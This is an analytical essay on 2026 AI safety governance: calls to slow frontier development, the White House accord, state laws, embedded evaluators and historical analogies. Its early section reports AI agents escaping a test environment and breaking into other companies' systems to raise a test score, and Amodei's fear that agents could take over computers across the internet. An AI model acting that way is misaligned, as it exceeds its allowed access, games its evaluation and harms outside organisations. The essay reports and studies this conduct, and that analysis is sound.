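On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, soon backed him. Less than seven months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because in February Anthropic argued that one company would achieve little by stopping alone, and in September Amodei asked for limits on every company. But a leader gives up little by supporting limits on everybody, so the companies' later actions are better evidence of a norm than their leaders' statements.

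### The incidents of the summer

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody had asked them to attack any company. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training its models.

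Other developers had similar incidents. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But safety researchers had warned for years that models might pursue a goal in ways their developers never intended, and companies were now reporting examples from their own laboratories.

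### The employees' letter and the Hassabis proposal

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

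The letter asked for the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these means as tools for use "if it ever becomes necessary". An early version of the letter had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by August 2.

The letter's signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division and a senior executive at Google DeepMind. In 2018, Google employees petitioned their own management to give up a military contract. Managers and staff signed the 2026 letter together and addressed it to the government, so it put little pressure on any company to change.

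The statement may have affected what its signers expected of one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who privately worried about the pace of AI could now see that more than a thousand colleagues at rival companies were willing to say so publicly.

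The companies' own statements were just as conditional. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's view that progress may become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world will need to pace it. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Anthropic had already promised in its policy to consider pausing in some situations. A Google researcher who signed the letter named Hassabis among the AI leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

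Hassabis had made a more concrete proposal in mid-July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, for a US-led standards body that would test frontier models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before deployment. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and a body for AI would need comparable powers to stop a developer from releasing a model that failed its tests.

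### What the leaders endorsed in September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was Amodei's worry that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over computers across the whole internet.

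Amodei also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, and he thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. The same argument could also justify delaying a pause further, since stronger models would teach researchers even more. The case for slowing down now therefore depends on Amodei's belief that the danger is growing faster than the ability to control it.

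He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever others did, but not to any particular speed. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that some kinds of coordination would need government support because they were legally difficult. Agreements among competitors carry the antitrust risk that worried members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

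AI leaders quickly backed Amodei's general call to slow down. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) appeared the same afternoon, and *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described a rare moment of agreement among the major companies. But the leaders favoured different measures.

| Who | Specific measure | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slower progress, with evaluators inside companies | Anthropic would admit evaluators alone, but speed limits needed other companies and governments |
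| Altman and OpenAI | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill to require evaluators inside companies | In July both had described pacing only as something that might become necessary |
| Hassabis | A standards body to test frontier models | Led by the United States; a proposal about testing, not speed |
| Musk | Rivals testing one another's models before release | Would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" |

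Only Amodei's proposal dealt directly with the speed of development. The other measures could slow a company down if tests took time or uncovered problems, but a company that passed quickly could continue at the same speed. Miranda Bogen, who studies AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find.

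The Trump administration was unsympathetic. David Sacks, who had delayed Trump's executive order in May, answered that companies did not need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. He was right that no law stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from slowing down alone, but he did not address Amodei's second step, an agreement among competitors, which might well require permission.

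### The White House accord

On September 29, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, where he is president. Jensen Huang signed for the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories included all five frontier developers, among them xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments of July 2023.

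The text fills one page, with a second page for signatures. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

- Internal controls should monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that their models do not get into other systems in unintended ways.
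- A separate internal team should check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. By Jurkovich's criteria, parts of the accord are specific enough to support a norm, because an outsider could tell if a company lacked an external auditor or a board committee. An outsider would find it much harder to tell whether the auditor had seen enough.

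None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop or release its models, which was the subject of Amodei's call. The accord also creates no legal duties or penalties. If an auditor finds that the controls have failed, the company's own directors decide what to do. This arrangement is weak because a company can ignore problems even when its own staff find them. The New York Times reported that day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's agents first broke into other organisations' computers.

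The signers disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance presented it as working with companies instead of regulating them.

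Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, by contrast, reported that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. The accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn them into laws or regulations. Vance's account fits the administration's other statements better, since Trump continued to dismiss calls for regulation.

### What the Senate blocked that day

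On the same Tuesday, a senator did block an AI safety bill, but the Senate never voted on it. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the chamber to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Belmore (2026), citing Warner's office, reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. We therefore can't tell from this episode how a majority would have voted.

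This bill was separate from two others. Earlier in September, a request for unanimous consent had also failed for a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Cruz was also negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but those talks had stalled by the morning of September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he wanted to move forward and was frustrated by the delay. He therefore did not oppose every AI safety law, even though he stopped Warner's.

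A draft under discussion in the Senate earlier that month went much further than the accord. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would have legally required AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a "duty of care") and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state laws on AI.

The procedure required every senator's consent, so a single objection could block Warner. This gave opponents the kind of advantage that Bloomfield attributes to norm antipreneurs. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

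### Amodei's November proposals

The November midterm elections changed the outlook for legislation. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders had joined the calls for an AI bill, as Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay outlining a law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could take over building its successors. A company might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

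This went well beyond the accord he had signed two months earlier. In September he had left companies and governments to work out the limits on speed, but now he suggested a number that lawmakers could debate.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Some on the left had a similar worry. In September, Noah's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) had called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but had also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

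Accounts of the reception of Amodei's essay differ. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes it as "chilly" outside Anthropic. But two days after the essay, the journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "begging" for limits (quoted in Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations*, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI still wanted some limits but other companies and the White House did not want the ones Amodei proposed.

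### What the companies gave up

By early December, no frontier developer was known to have abandoned a model or training run to slow the field down, though some had accepted shorter delays.

OpenAI's training pause in July came closest to what safety campaigners had asked for, but Altman described it as forced by the breach, not as a decision to let safety research catch up. OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, but it released the model nine days before Amodei published his essay, so the essay cannot have caused the delay.

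Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model is better evidence, because Anthropic announced it on the day of Amodei's second essay and no rival had promised to match it. But the delay applied to general release, so Anthropic could still develop the model and perhaps use it to speed up research, the kind of acceleration that worries Amodei most.

OpenAI also postponed selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Altman put it on September 29. This may protect its managers from investors who want faster growth. But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it was still trying to raise the money that pays for faster development.

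Those who agreed in principle had also disagreed over details. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic had both signed the employees' letter, but they differed over which measure a common limit should use. Their disagreement was technical and may have been justified, but a common limit cannot work until companies agree on the measure.

Musk's record is a reason to be cautious about endorsements. Four months after signing the 2023 open letter for a pause, he announced xAI, which became a frontier developer.

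If slowing down had become a norm, we would expect companies to make excuses for speed, according to Finnemore and Sikkink's test. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, and when Google held back its chatbots in 2022, they had to explain the delay. This changed somewhat in 2026, when Amodei explained in both essays why Anthropic kept building powerful models, citing the benefits of AI and the danger of leaving it to authoritarian states. But Anthropic also gave reasons for its six-week delay, and OpenAI presented a long list of more autonomous products on the day the companies signed the accord. People in the industry were still explaining both speed and delay, as we would expect while a norm is in dispute.

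### How far the norm had spread

Amodei, Hassabis and the employees behind the letter acted as norm entrepreneurs. They framed their call as "pacing", which suggests that progress will continue, whereas "pause" recalls a letter that the leading developers ignored in 2023.

The heads of four of the five frontier developers supported a slowdown in September, but that doesn't show that the norm had passed its tipping point. In Granovetter's model, support can be wide while conduct hardly changes. Suppose that each of the five will slow down only after the other four have done so. Every company then has a threshold of 4, so F(0) = 0 and none of them starts, even though all five could truthfully say that they want to slow down. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, described the problem in similar terms when he wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

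An enforceable law could satisfy all five thresholds at once, which explains why the companies addressed the government and why its refusal mattered so much. It also means that a company could sincerely support such a law without following a norm of slowing down, just as a person can want higher taxes for everyone without sending extra money to the treasury.

Slowing down also lacked the precision that Jurkovich requires of a norm. Nobody had agreed on how fast was too fast, so nobody could identify a violator. Amodei's waiting period would fix this if companies or legislators adopted it. By December 2026, slowing down was at most an emerging norm.

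The proposal to admit outside evaluators had advanced further. Anthropic could admit them without waiting for its rivals, OpenAI supported a bill to require it, and all six companies then accepted some form of outside assessment in the accord. Within three weeks, the least burdensome part of Amodei's plan had spread to every frontier company, at least on paper.

International agreement had barely begun. In November Amodei praised the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments understand an accident, but it would not limit what either country builds.

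### Why the leaders spoke up

The summer's incidents may have changed the leaders' minds. The best evidence is Axios's description of Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration who was rattled by the breach. Amodei also named the incident as one of the two things that had convinced him. This explanation fits others less well. Hassabis proposed his standards body before OpenAI disclosed the incident, and in their letter the employees gave the automation of AI research as their reason and did not mention any break-in. Work on the letter may also have started earlier, since gathering more than a thousand signatures takes time.

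The September debate also had a more immediate trigger. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) credits researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with starting the new interest in reform. Sacks suggested that it was "orchestrated".

Alternatively, the leaders may have revealed views they already held. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. In June 2026, before the disclosures, Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions moved far too slowly for AI. If several leaders had wanted to slow down but kept quiet about it, they would probably join quickly once one of them spoke, as they did in September. But they may also have agreed quickly because they had talked beforehand, since three of the companies were already discussing a standards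 body.

This explanation is more plausible for Hassabis, whose proposal came before the disclosures, than for Amodei. Amodei had never hidden his belief that AI was dangerous. He changed his mind about whether slowing down would help, and he says openly that he saw little sense in it in 2023.

The third possibility is that the companies wanted favourable rules. They had reason to expect regulation, and a company that expects regulation will want to help write it. Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that by early October, industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. The Senate draft would have spared developers from different rules in each state, and Amodei promised in his first essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

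Anthropic's position on cheaper rivals also matched its interests. It did not sign a July letter in which other companies defended openly available models. According to Willison, Amodei denied ever wanting to ban such models but called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Amodei gave security reasons, but distillation also lets competitors copy an expensive model at low cost.

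The content of the November plan is harder to explain by self-interest alone. It would require companies to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would mainly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and hardly affect a startup with an ordinary model. But if every leading company had to wait, those behind would have less chance to overtake, so the rule could protect Anthropic's position even while slowing it down. The six-week delay did not have that advantage, because rivals remained free to use the time.

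The leaders who called for a slowdown may have had different reasons. The incidents probably changed Altman's mind more than Hassabis's, and any of them could sincerely fear an accident while preferring the rules that burden his company least. The new Congress will make these motives easier to tell apart. A company that mainly wants favourable rules would probably work hardest to override state laws and resist any limit that delays its own next model, while one whose leaders have changed their minds would probably accept such a limit even when it is ahead.

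## What makes a safety norm hard to reverse?

A norm is entrenched when abandoning it has serious consequences and it survives when a leading supporter abandons it. The pledge to pause failed that test in February 2026. The norm of publishing system cards has done better. It outlasted lapses by Google, OpenAI and xAI, and now has some support in law. Besides legal force, a norm might last because outsiders check compliance, peers punish defectors, people in a profession see the rule as part of who they are, or customers or insurers depend on it.

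### What the laws require

Three laws now deal with the safety frameworks that companies once wrote voluntarily.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one, follow it and review it every year | Much the same | Assess and reduce serious risks, usually by giving regulators a framework |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
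| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

Stelling and colleagues explain that in Europe a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires a framework that meets set criteria. The European Commission can also restrict a model's sale. Neither American law gives officials a general power to block a release. New York's legislature passed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped when the governor negotiated changes to the bill.

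The American fines are small for companies of this size. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, whereas a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million.

Breaches may also be hard to detect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The law does protect whistleblowers, and it forbids companies from making materially false statements about following their frameworks.

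Legal force still makes a norm harder to abandon. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in a day, but no governor or company can revoke California's SB 53 alone. The main weakness of SB 53 is that Congress could override it. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. A law can also fail to protect a norm when officials want to evade it, as the American ban on torture did after 2001.

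### Anthropic's two documents

Companies write their own frameworks, so they decide much of what SB 53 requires of them. Gallagher accuses Anthropic of giving the state a thinner document than its Responsible Scaling Policy, and so treating the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments". She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the thinner document, because it is easy to follow.

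Anthropic had explained the arrangement in December 2025, before Gallagher made her charge. The legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, would satisfy SB 53 and similar laws. The Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary and describe what Anthropic thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments still describes the arrangement this way.

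The explanation is reasonable, because a company that risks a fine for every ambitious promise will make fewer of them. But it doesn't rebut the charge, because on both accounts the more ambitious promises are in the document that the state cannot enforce.

Filing the full policy might not have saved the pause pledge. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published both when it dropped the pledge. Anthropic wrote in December that the law would stop companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly", but they can still do so openly. The law would have mattered more if Anthropic had kept the pledge in its legal framework and then broken it, because the state could have sought a fine.

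### How a law can fix a weak version of a norm

Lawmakers often copy what an industry already does, because they know it is feasible and companies are less likely to fight it. Once that practice is law, companies treat it as the target, and their lawyers check only whether they have met it. Anyone who wants stricter rules must then persuade legislators to reopen a settled compromise. If a national law later copies the same text and overrides stricter state laws, states can no longer require more than that minimum.

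SB 53 shows the beginning of this process. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have made developers liable for some harms and required them to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, describes SB 53 as lighter and more flexible, with requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. A draft from summer 2025 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the state senate had passed its version by 37 votes to 0. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise what many frontier companies already did.

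*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies' safety work can steer lawmakers towards this kind of result. When companies run their own evaluations and make conditional promises, they become the technical authorities, and voluntary standards start to seem like the natural basis for law. In 2024, for example, Amodei cited the "nascency" of the science of AI evaluations as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively. The paper does not claim that the safety work is useless or insincere. Its examples show that this work can serve a company's interest in lighter rules, but they do not show how much lawmakers would have demanded without it.

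Karnofsky, who helped invent the pause pledge, had hoped for a better result. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected voluntary practices to become a floor for regulation if political will proved strong. In California they did become a floor, but nobody has yet added stricter requirements. Even so, the law now requires large developers to have a framework, which matters most for the companies that cared least about having one.

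Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, sees SB 53's lack of detail as a possible strength because the technology changes too fast for politicians to set good technical standards. Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write them, but says companies shouldn't either. In American accounting, an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

### Inspecting nuclear plants, trusting chemical plants

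Two older industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, one with inspectors and the other without.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other operators, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. The grades are confidential, but the institute's head has announced them to the chief executives at a private annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also considers them when it sets premiums.

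Peer pressure among nuclear power companies worked much better once a regulator had shown that it would close a plant. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, takes its title from the companies' belief that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. Rees describes how the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives soon left.

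Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. The institute probably contributed to the decline, but the regulator also became stricter after 1979 and operators gained experience. Both the institute and the regulator still missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

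In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the chemical industry's main American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted a set of principles and detailed codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. They assessed their own progress without outside checks, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

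King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the toxic releases that factories report to the federal government to measure how these companies performed. They weighted each chemical by how harmful it was and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. They followed members and non-members from before the programme began until the mid-1990s. Companies with dirtier factories were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

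The companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so the study cannot prove that Responsible Care slowed improvement, but it gives strong reason to doubt that a code without checks or penalties sped it up. King and Lenox suspected that poor performers joined for the reputation and that nobody could tell them apart from sincere members. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) later found that plants in the programme had fewer accidents than comparable plants. A company suffers directly when its own plant explodes, whereas its pollution mostly harms its neighbours, so self-regulation may have worked better where it matched the company's own interest. In the 2000s the association began requiring members to get outside certification.

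### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to move from the chemical industry's model towards the nuclear industry's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR would have employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six people received company equipment and workspace.

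METR's rights to publish had also improved. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. Under the new terms, Anthropic has no veto but can still require redactions, as it did for METR's November assessment.

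METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the danger that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An evaluator that Anthropic fully controlled would have been unlikely to publish that.

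Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls it "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it, and Transluce will report what OpenAI refused.

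Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable ones. But an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee. Transluce accepts no payment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo can also publicly explain how OpenAI limited its work.

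NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling the less demanding White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. He still welcomed the scheme because nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. Transluce and OpenAI plan to broaden access after the pilot, in early 2027.

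| Scheme | What outsiders see | Who learns the result | What a bad result can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear institute | The plant and its staff at work | The operator, rival executives and the insurer | Peer pressure, higher premiums and attention from a regulator that can close the plant |
| Responsible Care before certification | Nothing | The trade association | Very little |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and extensive private data | The public, after redactions | Public criticism |
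| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records | The public, after redactions; a board committee sees everything | Public criticism, or action by the committee |

None of the evaluators can block a release. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR is too small, and that it is too close to the AI companies because, by METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and it shares a research centre with some of the companies.

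The nuclear case suggests that AI evaluators' lack of power matters more than their social ties to the companies. Nuclear operators funded the institute and lent it staff, so it was hardly independent of the industry. But no single operator could dismiss it, and a bad grade had consequences. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed terms with evaluators separately, so either company could end its scheme without the other's consent. Doing so would now attract attention, which gives the practice some protection, though Anthropic's pause pledge had that protection too.

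### Peers, professions and insurers

Companies have more reason to punish a peer for breaking a safety norm when its mistakes hurt them. Nuclear operators were hurt by each other's mistakes, and because most of them held local monopolies in the 1980s, they could share their problems without helping a competitor. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an agreement to punish one of them might break antitrust law. They have mostly put pressure on each other through criticism, such as Samuel Marks's complaint when xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. xAI published a card in August 2025, about six weeks after the release, but it is unclear whether the criticism prompted it. The White House accord gives companies no way to penalise a member that ignores its standards.

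Professional identity can protect a rule when leaders want to break it, as it did among the American interrogators who thought torture dishonourable. But a profession may bend its rules for an important client. An independent investigation in 2015 found that officials of the American Psychological Association had worked with the Defense Department to keep ethical guidelines loose enough to let psychologists take part in interrogations after 2001. Members' sense of what a psychologist should do had not prevented this, but it helped to correct it a decade later, when the association voted almost unanimously after the investigation to ban them from national security interrogations.

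AI researchers don't need a licence, and no professional body can discipline them. The different results of the Google protests in 2018 and 2024 suggest that their influence depends on how much their employers need them. If AI takes over much of the research, employers may need them even less.

Customers can make a rule harder to reverse if they build their own business around it. A hospital that must show regulators how a model was tested, for example, would object if the developer stopped publishing test results. But customers can also demand that a developer drop a rule, as the Pentagon did when it told Anthropic to remove its restrictions.

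Insurers have a financial reason to care about safety, and the nuclear insurer took safety into account when setting its prices. Insurers can do this only for risks they agree to cover. In late 2025, several American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect how a company manages it. Insurers also use records of past losses to price risks, and no such records exist for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

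### Facial recognition since 2020

In June 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, three large technology companies restricted their facial recognition products within four days of each other. Researchers had already shown that some of these systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Several cities and states passed laws at around the same time, so we can compare how long the company and legal limits lasted.

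| Who | Restraint | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, June 8, 2020 | Won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometric system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Barred police from using its face-matching tool for a year, June 10, 2020 | Extended the bar indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft | Refused sales to US police until a national law existed, June 11, 2020 | In 2024 also barred US police from using OpenAI's models on its cloud for facial recognition |
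| San Francisco | Banned use by city agencies, 2019 | Kept the ban, but police asked outside agencies to run searches |
| New Orleans | Banned police use, December 2020 | Allowed it for violent crimes, July 2022 |
| Virginia | Banned most local police use, from July 2021 | Replaced the ban with conditions, from July 2022 |
| California | Banned it in police body cameras for three years, from 2020 | Let the ban expire at the start of 2023 |

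Amazon's and Microsoft's limits appear to have survived to 2026, longer than three of the four laws, although we might expect law to entrench a norm most firmly. The companies that set limits gave up little business by doing so. Microsoft said in 2020 that it did not sell facial recognition to American police, and IBM was leaving a market in which it was a minor supplier. Police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, which never adopted such limits. Like the refusal of military work, the restraint spread only among companies that did not depend on the business.

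Company limits also left room for dispute about what they covered. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition software. Amazon denied relaxing its rule and said the software had many uses other than comparing faces. IBM said its British contract was consistent with its 2020 promise, which concerned "general-purpose" products. Outsiders had no contract or regulator to consult in either case.

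The laws applied whichever company supplied the software, so they restrained police more while they lasted. Fearing crime, legislators loosened them in public votes that opponents could contest. New Orleans and Virginia also kept some conditions on police use. Even a law still in force could fail without outside oversight. In 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that for two years New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras, despite the city's restrictions.

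### When entrenchment does harm

A norm that is hard to reverse is also hard to correct. Karnofsky argues that rigid commitments help only if the people who write them predict the future well. Otherwise they can bind a company to actions that do little for safety, divert its safety staff from better work, and encourage people to satisfy the letter of a rule they think is pointless. He also fears that burdensome rules with small benefits will turn people against safety measures in general. Williams and Freund, who were more troubled than Karnofsky by the loss of the pause pledge, also warn the industry against settling too early on one approach.

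A law can preserve a rule after many specialists have changed their minds about it, as has happened in embryo research. Since 1990 British law has forbidden scientists to grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. For decades the limit barely affected their work, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams came close to the limit and stopped their experiments because of it. The main international society of stem cell researchers dropped its own absolute ban in 2021, but the British limit remained. Supporters of the limit can argue that the law should work this way, because scientists who want to do an experiment are not the only people entitled to judge it.

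Rules about AI could go out of date much sooner. A law that defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it will miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computation. A test that was difficult one year may no longer be informative the next. Karnofsky's objection is strongest for technical details like these and weaker for duties like reporting test results honestly, which should remain useful however models change.

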